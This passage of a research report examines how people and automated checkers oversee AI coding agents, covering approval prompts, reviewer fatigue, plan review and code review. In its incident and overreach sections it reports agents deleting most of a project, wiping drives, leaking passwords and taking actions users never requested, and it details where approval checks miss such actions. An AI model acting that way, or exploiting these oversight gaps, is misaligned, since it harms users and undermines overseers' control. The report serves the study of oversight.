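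Still, clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* often blamed their fatigue on irrelevant or badly timed alerts, such as one that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

### How much attention full review needs

A person can catch more dangerous actions by reviewing fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and a filter forwards the 10 riskiest to a person. Those 10 include 90 per cent of the dangerous actions, and the person, who has time to study them, recognises 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. The filter and the person together catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of all the dangerous actions. If the person has to review all 100 and recognises only half of the dangerous ones, they catch 50 per cent.

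A reviewer with ten minutes can spend a minute on each of 10 actions but only six seconds on each of 100. Reviewers can therefore miss more as requests multiply even if they aren't tired.

Full review wins again when the person recognises more than 81 per cent of the dangers across all 100 actions. More generally, let s be the share of dangers that the filter forwards, q the reviewer's detection rate on the short list and f the rate on the full list. Full review catches more when:

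f > s × q, or equivalently f/q > s

Reviewing every action therefore catches more dangers than selective review only if the reviewer keeps a larger fraction of their careful detection rate than the fraction of dangers the filter finds. If the filter finds 90 per cent of the dangers, the reviewer must lose less than a tenth of their careful rate. If the 10 forwarded actions contain only half of the dangers, selective review catches 45 per cent, and even a hurried reviewer catches more by looking at everything. At the detection rates in the example, the filter has to find at least 56 per cent of the dangers to be worth using.

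The 90 actions that the filter holds back contain 10 per cent of the dangers, an average of about 0.11 per cent each. Forwarding one more action increases the number of dangers caught only if it lowers the reviewer's detection rate by less than about 0.11 percentage points. If the rate falls steadily from 90 to 50 per cent as the list grows from 10 to 100 actions, each extra action lowers it by about 0.44 points, four times that limit.

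### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied this idea to 125 coding-agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting files. A language model scored the risk of the less obvious actions, and the simulation forwarded everything above a chosen score to an imaginary reviewer. After C reviews without error, that reviewer's reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent:

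reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Best share of actions to forward | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when forwarding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, forwarding everything let through 57 per cent of the dangerous actions, compared with 42 per cent at the best forwarding rate. But Turan assumed the curve for how reviewers tire and did not measure it in people. Forwarding everything predictably does worse when reliability falls this steeply, and Turan describes the result as a consequence of the assumption.

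The curve is also harsher than some of the human evidence. With a capacity of 25, the imaginary reviewer's reliability falls to 20 per cent at the 65th review, while the English mammography experts showed no measurable loss over 200 cases. At the start, however, the curve is too generous, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The mix of actions is also unusual, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125, or two thirds, as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A much larger share of a real agent's actions would probably be safe, so a good filter could remove more of them, but the reviewer would also encounter dangerous actions less often.

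### Deferring to people whose accuracy changes

Turan credits the idea that reviewers tire to research on learning to defer, in which a system learns when to answer by itself and when to hand a case to a person. The usual rule is to hand over a case if the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. Most early methods treated the person's accuracy as constant.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's accuracy as dependent on how many cases they have already handled. Its system, FALCON, assumes that people improve briefly as they warm up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90 per cent, peaks at 100 and falls towards 70. Only cases sent to the person add to their workload, so each request can make the person less accurate on later ones. In tests on four sets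 of images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume constant human accuracy, whatever share of cases went to the person. However, the people in these tests were simulated using the same family of curves that the system was trained on.

Mou and colleagues came closer to real behaviour by using accuracy curves from three people who had labelled photographs. Their system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. For example, if the machine has an 85 per cent chance of being right, the system hands the case to the person when their chance is 92 per cent but keeps it when their chance has fallen to 80 per cent. In simulation, this raised combined accuracy over a fixed rule by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for the three people. When the researchers replayed the people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish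 from chance.

Deferral only partly suits the oversight of agents. In image labelling, the machine can give its own answer when the person tires, and someone can later check which was right. With an agent, the machine's own action needs checking, so holding back a request means the action goes ahead without human review. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely sends cases to the person can't detect when they have recovered.

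## Asking a person to approve each action of an agent

Whether approval prompts protect anyone depends on how often a person recognises a dangerous action among many harmless ones. The previous section's figures for this rate came from assumptions or from other fields, such as mammography. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct measurement of it for coding agents.

### What a prompt leaves out

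*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file afterwards. The user had to work out from the code that nothing else would change. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the script's editing command, which can change other files too. Someone who meant to allow one small edit could allow a whole class of edits with the same keystroke.

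A person needs to know at least four things to answer an approval prompt well, and none of them may be clear from the text of the command. The table's examples come from Zhong and colleagues and from Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

| What the person needs to know | Why the command may not reveal it |
|---|---|
| What will it do? | `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains |
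| What will it affect? | The agent may believe that a shared resource is only a test copy |
| Did I ask for this? | "Clean up old branches" may have meant only those on the user's own computer |
| Can I undo it? | A user can often restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back a leaked password |

The person has a clear advantage on the third question because they know what they meant. Anthropic found that when its automatic checker let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The other three questions depend on facts about code and systems that the person may not know. Mitchell and colleagues add that an approver has to follow the agent's plan, its current state and its earlier actions, and judge each request as an expert in the task would.

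Many people don't try to review every request carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Many try to save their attention for certain requests, with 77 per cent looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. These habits are self-reported, so the true level of care is probably lower.

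### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 professional testers recruited and paid by a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

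The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands, while auto mode's checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many times their decisions differed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

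Adding the testers to the checker would have helped very little. If a refusal by either had stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the checker alone.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during sessions, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The term "approval fatigue" describes this decline, but the decline accounts for only about 4 per cent of the misses. If every tester had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, which would have prevented roughly 36 of the 910 misses.

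Fatigue may explain more if it includes habits formed before the test. Testers could have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their daily work, which would lower even the early figure. The decline is also open to question, because Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester saw the command. If fast clickers got through more prompts, the decline may partly reflect which testers reached the later ones.

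Most of the misses need another explanation. The dangerous prompt was a single exception in a run of ordinary ones, so habituation, rarity and over-trust, all described in the previous section, could each have contributed, but the study can't show which did.

Low stakes could also explain some of the approvals. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have understood the command and decided that it could do no harm in a test environment. The study counts every such approval as a miss. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The figure of 13.6 per cent is therefore good evidence about people clicking through prompts on someone else's code, but weaker evidence about an engineer about to change a live database.

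Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells both the agent and the checker and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In a comment on the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the checker would still have let through 11 per cent of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

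Another gap is that the study reports only misses, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic's earlier tests partly fill this gap. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. If those errors were independent, about 11 per cent of harmless 30-action runs would have at least one false alarm, which would be a high failure rate under an "all must pass" rule. Here, though, the agent usually finds another way to do the same thing, so most false alarms lead to a retry rather than a failed task.

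### The same grain with a different judge

The testers and the checker both judge one command at a time, so the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent does not show whether fine-grained oversight works worse. To test whether people catch more when they judge larger units of work, researchers would have to give some people single commands and others a plan, a batch of commands or a finished change, with the same danger hidden in each.

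The result suggests that judging single actions can work well for a judge whose attention doesn't fall. The checker also judges each action in context. According to Anthropic's earlier account, it reads all of the user's messages and the agent's previous actions. It treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates what the script does. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the checker to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including those explanations and the results of earlier commands, the checker got worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

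### Non-programmers who refused more

People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Those asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that overreached.

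Nothing real was at stake in this study either, so low stakes alone can't explain the testers' result. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Overreach was common, at 7 actions in 18, and the session was short. Any of these differences could have helped. The task also differed, since someone may turn down $12 travel insurance just because they don't want it, which takes no skill at spotting danger.

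For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10 of the 18, including all the overreach, to the person. This group blocked 53.9 per cent, so showing fewer prompts brought no visible gain. Eighteen prompts may have demanded too little attention for the cut to save much.

The third group made coarser judgments. Before the day began, they set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach. After adjustment, that was 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action blocked (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32).

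Broad rules gave weaker protection here, largely because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were shown. The rules themselves let few such actions through, since 133 of the 148 that went ahead had a person's explicit approval. Yan's data can't show why this group approved more than the others. A broad rule is also hard to set well, since "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. But only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private data, even though every private-data action in the day was overreach.

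### Prompts in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in its earlier account. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were sound. The settings people choose are more informative. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything that runs through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

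Many users have therefore already stopped judging single actions, and the realistic alternative to an automatic checker is often no review at all. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often. Perhaps they use agents more, but the finding gives little reason to expect that warning people about the risks will make them read approval prompts.

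Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

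These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, perhaps because the agent does more in auto mode. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode the riskier one. Users also choose their mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison is a reason to doubt that manual approval is safer, but it can't establish how much safer auto mode is.

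### When agents damage files

Reports from users show what happens when approval fails outside an experiment. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that nobody had exploited. Agents had overwritten source code, wiped whole drives and leaked passwords. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved permanent loss.

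The researchers traced each report to the model, the software around it, the user's review, or some combination of these. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

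The 80 cases are evidence against removing review altogether, since nobody was watching when the damage happened, but they don't show that a person asked to approve each action would have prevented it. People also seldom report the sessions in which automatic approval worked well, so we can't estimate an accident rate for either approach from these cases. Zhong and colleagues say users switch approval prompts off because there are so many of them, which fits Anthropic's usage data.

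Asking less often would not help in the 31 cases with uninformative prompts. For those, the researchers propose showing people effects instead of commands. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and lists the files it has added, altered, renamed or deleted. The user then accepts or rejects the result. This replaces many small judgments about code with one larger judgment about the changes to the files. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents used the same information to find and undo the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user would have had to notice them in the final list.

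### How experienced users supervise

Heavy users of agents tend to stop approving each action individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* (2026), notes on the same study, puts the share at more than 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

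Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise, which is to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. The surveys give this some support. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. These faults concern the direction of the work and may not be visible in any single command.

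The figures are also consistent with less flattering explanations. Someone who approves everything automatically has no prompts to refuse, so interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, and interruptions would rise even if the person paid no more attention. The Decoder stresses that the rise is small compared with the growth in automatic approval. Claude Code also used to require manual approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they preferred. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake, and the study didn't measure how many dangerous actions each group let through.

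### Approving a plan instead

The most obvious coarser alternative is to have a person approve the agent's plan before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, against 3 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But a plan contains many decisions, and a person can object to any of them. If someone has an independent 3 per cent chance of refusing each of 30 prompts, they have a 60 per cent chance of refusing at least one, which is higher than the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans.

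People may also reject a plan out of preference. A developer might send one back because it uses an unfamiliar library or because they have thought of another feature. This gives the developer useful control, but it doesn't mean they have detected an error. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, which a plain "no" doesn't do.

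Experiments with known errors give a better idea of how well people judge plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table gives the share of people who got a correct result. Experts rated the original plans from 1 to 5.

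| Task | Rating of original plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
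| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Editing the plan clearly helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one. It clearly hurt with the alarms, where the plan was already right. On all three tasks with a top-rated plan, people's edits lowered its quality on average. Approving single actions clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this error, because the agent made it while carrying out the plan.

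He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the plan. They counted trust as well placed if a person trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted any other. On average, trust was well placed about 50 per cent of the time, whether or not people had worked on the plan. Most people trusted nearly every plan, so they were usually right only when the plan was good.

This measure is a little harsh. The plan for the credit card payment received a 3, yet it led to the correct result 78 per cent of the time without human help, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, a very weak model by 2026 standards. Participants had only just learned the strict format that plans had to follow, which may account for some of the damage from editing. These limitations less easily explain why involvement didn't improve people's trust, since people had just spent time on the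 plan they were judging.

The experienced developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study trusted plans in a similar way. A plausible plan can reassure people about an agent's actions even when the plan doesn't determine what the agent does.

Prompting people to think harder about a plan has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Before their final verdict, some participants had to say what a step in the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically clear only against the failures group, not against the group that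 got no extra question. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group with no extra question. The experiment doesn't establish that such questions help.

Checking at a few points during the work may suit people better than approving every action or checking only at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that they commonly checked the result, looked for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time this process takes. Checking too often wastes time on correct steps, while checking only at the end means redoing more work after an early error. In a test with 48 people, 81 per cent preferred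 these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 per cent less time.

That result favours finer-grained checks over a single final judgment, in line with Emadi's calculations about spacing checks. The test didn't include a group that approved every step, although one of the eight people in the first study said they would rather do the task themselves than check each step. It also measured time and preference on tasks where people could redo the work, so it is weak evidence about irreversible actions.

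### Where single approvals still make sense

Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. In an earlier account, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. The checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

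A person who replaces the checker would have to catch more than about 83 per cent of such actions to do better. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer, even at the start of a session. An engineer who sees two or three prompts a day, knows the system and will have to repair any damage might reach that rate, although no study here has measured it. The engineer can also review actions that the checker has already passed, where even a modest detection rate adds some protection.

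Asking first is most justified when nobody can undo the action. The system built by Zhong and colleagues lets agents change files freely in a temporary area, but it asks before an agent reads a file such as a private key, because no later review can reverse a leak. Many practitioners would go further. Of those who responded to Salerno and colleagues, 62 per cent said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent said they would never grant it full administrative control.

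Such a prompt also has to give the person enough information to answer it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. In the billing repair, the command that rewrites customer records should require its own approval. The person should see how many records it will change, whether the database is the live one and whether a backup exists.

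## Reading code line by line and agent logs step by step

Unlike someone answering approval prompts, a person who reviews finished work can see the result, take their time and compare one part with another. Programmers have worked this way for decades, and in most teams a second programmer reads each change before it joins the main program. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a set of edits to one or more files that the reviewer can comment on, approve or send back.

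### What a reader can find in a line

Close reading works well when all the evidence of a fault is in one place. *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on code review, planted two such bugs in a program for an online shop. A reader could find either one without opening a second file. The documentation for one function set a 10 per cent discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code tested whether the level was greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. In another file, a missing instruction made the program charge British customers twice the correct shipping cost.

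Other faults appear only when the reader compares two parts of the code. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli used a code change that let people rearrange columns in a file browser. One function took the old position and then the new one, but another part of the code called it with the two positions swapped. Software researchers call this a delocalized defect because, although each line makes sense alone, finding the fault depends on combining knowledge of several parts of the code.

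Some faults have no line at all. The table gives examples from the billing repair.

| Fault | What the reviewer has to compare |
|---|---|
| A test uses "greater than" where it needs "at least" | The line and the rule it should follow |
| A function receives the old and new plans in the wrong order | Two parts of the code |
| Nobody dealt with customers on annual plans | The whole change and the original request |
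| The code corrects invoices afterwards instead of fixing the calculation | The whole change and other ways of doing the job |

Baum and colleagues also tested the working memory of 45 of their reviewers. Those with higher scores found more of the delocalized defects (correlation 0.24) but no more of the others (−0.01). The first correlation is modest and comes from only six defects, but it fits the idea that defects spread over several places put more strain on a reader's memory.

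Neither experiment included a planted design flaw or missing feature, so the case that line-by-line readers overlook these rests mainly on logic and on a similar experiment by Zhang, in which model judges that checked only the claims in an answer missed what the answer left out. Records of real reviews can't show what reviewers overlook, because they contain only what reviewers noticed. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites a study in which 75 per cent of the defects that reviewers found would make the code harder to develop further but did not stop it working. A team that relies on review mainly to catch malfunctions may be expecting too much of it.

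### Smaller changes and slower reading

The experiment by Baum and colleagues is good evidence for finer-grained oversight. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. They had no time limit and looked only for code that would not work correctly.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
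| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Lines read per hour | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |
| Defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

Some of the gap could come from harder bugs in the large changes, so the researchers also compared one type of bug, the swapped inputs. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers found it (76 per cent). In large change A, 9 of the 25 people who reviewed it before the other large change found a bug of the same type (36 per cent). Tiredness doesn't explain the drop, because 10 of the other 25, who reviewed change A last, found the same bug. The developers who completed the experiment may have been unusually patient, since only 50 of the 92 who finished the first review finished all three.

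The small change was also self-contained, with the swapped call and the definition both inside its 31 lines. If someone cut change A into 16 pieces of that length, the call might land in one piece and the definition in another, and a reviewer who judged each piece separately would be unable to see the conflict. The experiment therefore supports giving reviewers small, self-contained changes, but not asking them to judge lines in isolation.

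Popular advice on how much code to review at once, and how fast, is more exact than the evidence for it. An article on CM Crossroads recommends that reviewers read about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and go no faster than 500 lines an hour. The figures come from a study by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. The study measured effectiveness by the number of defects found per line. That number can fall because reviewers miss more defects or because large changes contain fewer defects per line, for example when a programmer has mostly moved old code.

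Baum and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because its defects were known, and the results don't show a clear speed limit. Reviewers went through change A more than twice as fast as change B and found the same share of defects in each, but A contained a lot of moved code and B was more intricate. Reviewers who took longer found more defects, with a correlation of 0.35 for all defects and 0.44 for the delocalized ones. Slower reading may well help, although reviewers who find more defects also spend more time writing about them.

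The pattern is less consistent in records from working projects. Rahman and colleagues searched 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects for files that still had a hidden bug after review. The rate was above 60 per cent in pull requests that changed two or three files, 35 per cent in those that changed ten, and above 59 per cent in those that changed more than twenty. The researchers suggest that very small changes can give reviewers too little context.

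That would be a useful warning about fine-grained oversight if Rahman and colleagues had a better measure of hidden bugs. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to touch it included a commit (a saved set of edits) that changed the file and had a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail" in its description. By this standard, 57 per cent of files had a hidden bug. Two programmers checked a sample and found that the keywords identified fixes accurately, but a fix may address a fault that was years old or unrelated to the earlier change. Small pull requests may also be common in code that people are already repairing.

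### Where attention goes within a change

Even when a reviewer can see every line, some lines get more attention than others. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and people tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, 106 people reviewed the same change, which had a discount bug in one file and a shipping bug in another. Some saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw the reverse. When the discount file came first, 34 of 56 people found its bug (61 per cent), compared with 18 of 50 (36 per cent) when it came last. For the shipping bug, 26 of 50 found it when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a gap that could easily be chance. Only 26 people found both bugs, and most of the 106 thought the position of the file had made no difference to them.

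The effect appears to be much weaker in everyday work. Rahman and colleagues found hidden bugs in 56.7 per cent of files in first position and 61.5 per cent of files in thirtieth. This small difference is statistically clear because the sample is so large, but position explains almost none of the variation between files.

Rahman and colleagues found a stronger pattern in reviewers' comments. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7 per cent, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60 per cent. Reviewers seem to spread their attention more thinly over larger changes. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix afterwards, which the researchers call an "attention-effectiveness gap". But complicated files probably get more comments and have more bugs, so this doesn't prove that the comments were useless.

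Attempts to direct reviewers' attention have had limited success. Baum and colleagues arranged the parts of a change so that related code appeared together, but couldn't establish that this helped. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who read the tests before the program found more defects in the tests than other reviewers did, and the same proportion in the program.

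Checklists may help or hinder depending on the task. The magazine Horizons reports a study in which Wurzel Gonçalves and her team gave 70 developers no help, a simple checklist, or a guided checklist that specified what to check, where and when. The guided checklist helped inexperienced reviewers with simple code, but the simple checklist worked better on complex code. Wurzel Gonçalves attributes this difference to the guided checklist restricting how people explored the code. The comparison is tentative because participants found few defects with any kind of help, about one in eight in the simple code and fewer in the complex code. It suggests that prescribed steps can hinder a reviewer who needs to follow a problem from file to file.

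### When AI writes most of the code

All these experiments used code that people had written at a pace other people could read, but AI has increased that pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, with output measured in merged pull requests, the ones that reach the main program. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of them, according to the company's labels.

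The number of people reviewing code grew by half, while the number of pull requests tripled. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

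In absolute numbers, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. That steady three a month looks like a limit on how much close review people were able or willing to do, although a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment.

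The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and claim no more than that. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides that removing the change is better than repairing it. If the billing repair left out customers on annual plans, the company might not hear about it until those customers renewed, and a developer would then probably write another fix. If the repair worked but left the code messy, nobody would revert it.

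Bug fixes, a second possible sign of trouble, did increase. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI use multiplied each developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or faults in new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But this check could not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

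The revert rate stayed flat while the share of changes with human comments fell by almost half. If human review had been preventing many serious and obvious failures, and nothing had replaced it, reverts should have risen. Automated reviewers may have caught those failures, or people may never have caught many of them. The company's records don't show which explanation is right, and they contain no direct measure of defects, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain.

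Human review of code is also declining in AI research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts. Fewer comments could partly mean that the code needed less correction, but researchers at the leading companies also say they are reading less code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

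Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and propose testing the understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, which might include hundreds of separate changes, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how they carried out the work, but would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they had fixed the problem. This is a coarse judgment on a small sample, and it addresses a weakness of pull-request approval, which records that someone clicked a button but not what they understood. No trial has yet shown that it would catch more faults.

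### Review comments from machines

If people can't read everything, a model can read it first and point them to suspicious lines. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model it trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the human reviewers OpenAI had hired, but it also flagged trivial issues and bugs that did not exist. Adjusting it to find more real bugs also made it flag more of both. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

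The trade-off gets worse as the number of lines grows. Suppose a tool wrongly flags one correct line in 200. On a 400-line repair, it raises about two false alarms. If only one repair in ten contains a real bug, and the tool always finds it, the reviewer must check about 20 false alarms for every real bug. The clinicians in the earlier studies of medical alerts had learned to dismiss most of them, and a programmer could easily pick up the same habit.

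Newer models are very good at finding familiar kinds of bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one textbook mistake, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong, in each of five short functions. Anthropic's model Claude found all five every time. Detection was much less consistent for bugs that broke a rule specific to the business or field the code was for. Four AI reviewers, running on models from three families, examined five functions with such bugs five times each, without a description of what the code should do. Detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the function and the model.

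Five functions are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a detection rate doesn't measure false complaints. Still, the difference between the two kinds of bug is easy to understand. A model can recognise a wrong leap-year rule because the right one is public knowledge. But if the billing company charges for partial months by the day and the code charges by the week, the code can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who knows how the company bills could spot this quickly, perhaps from a single invoice, while a line-by-line reader without that knowledge might never see it.

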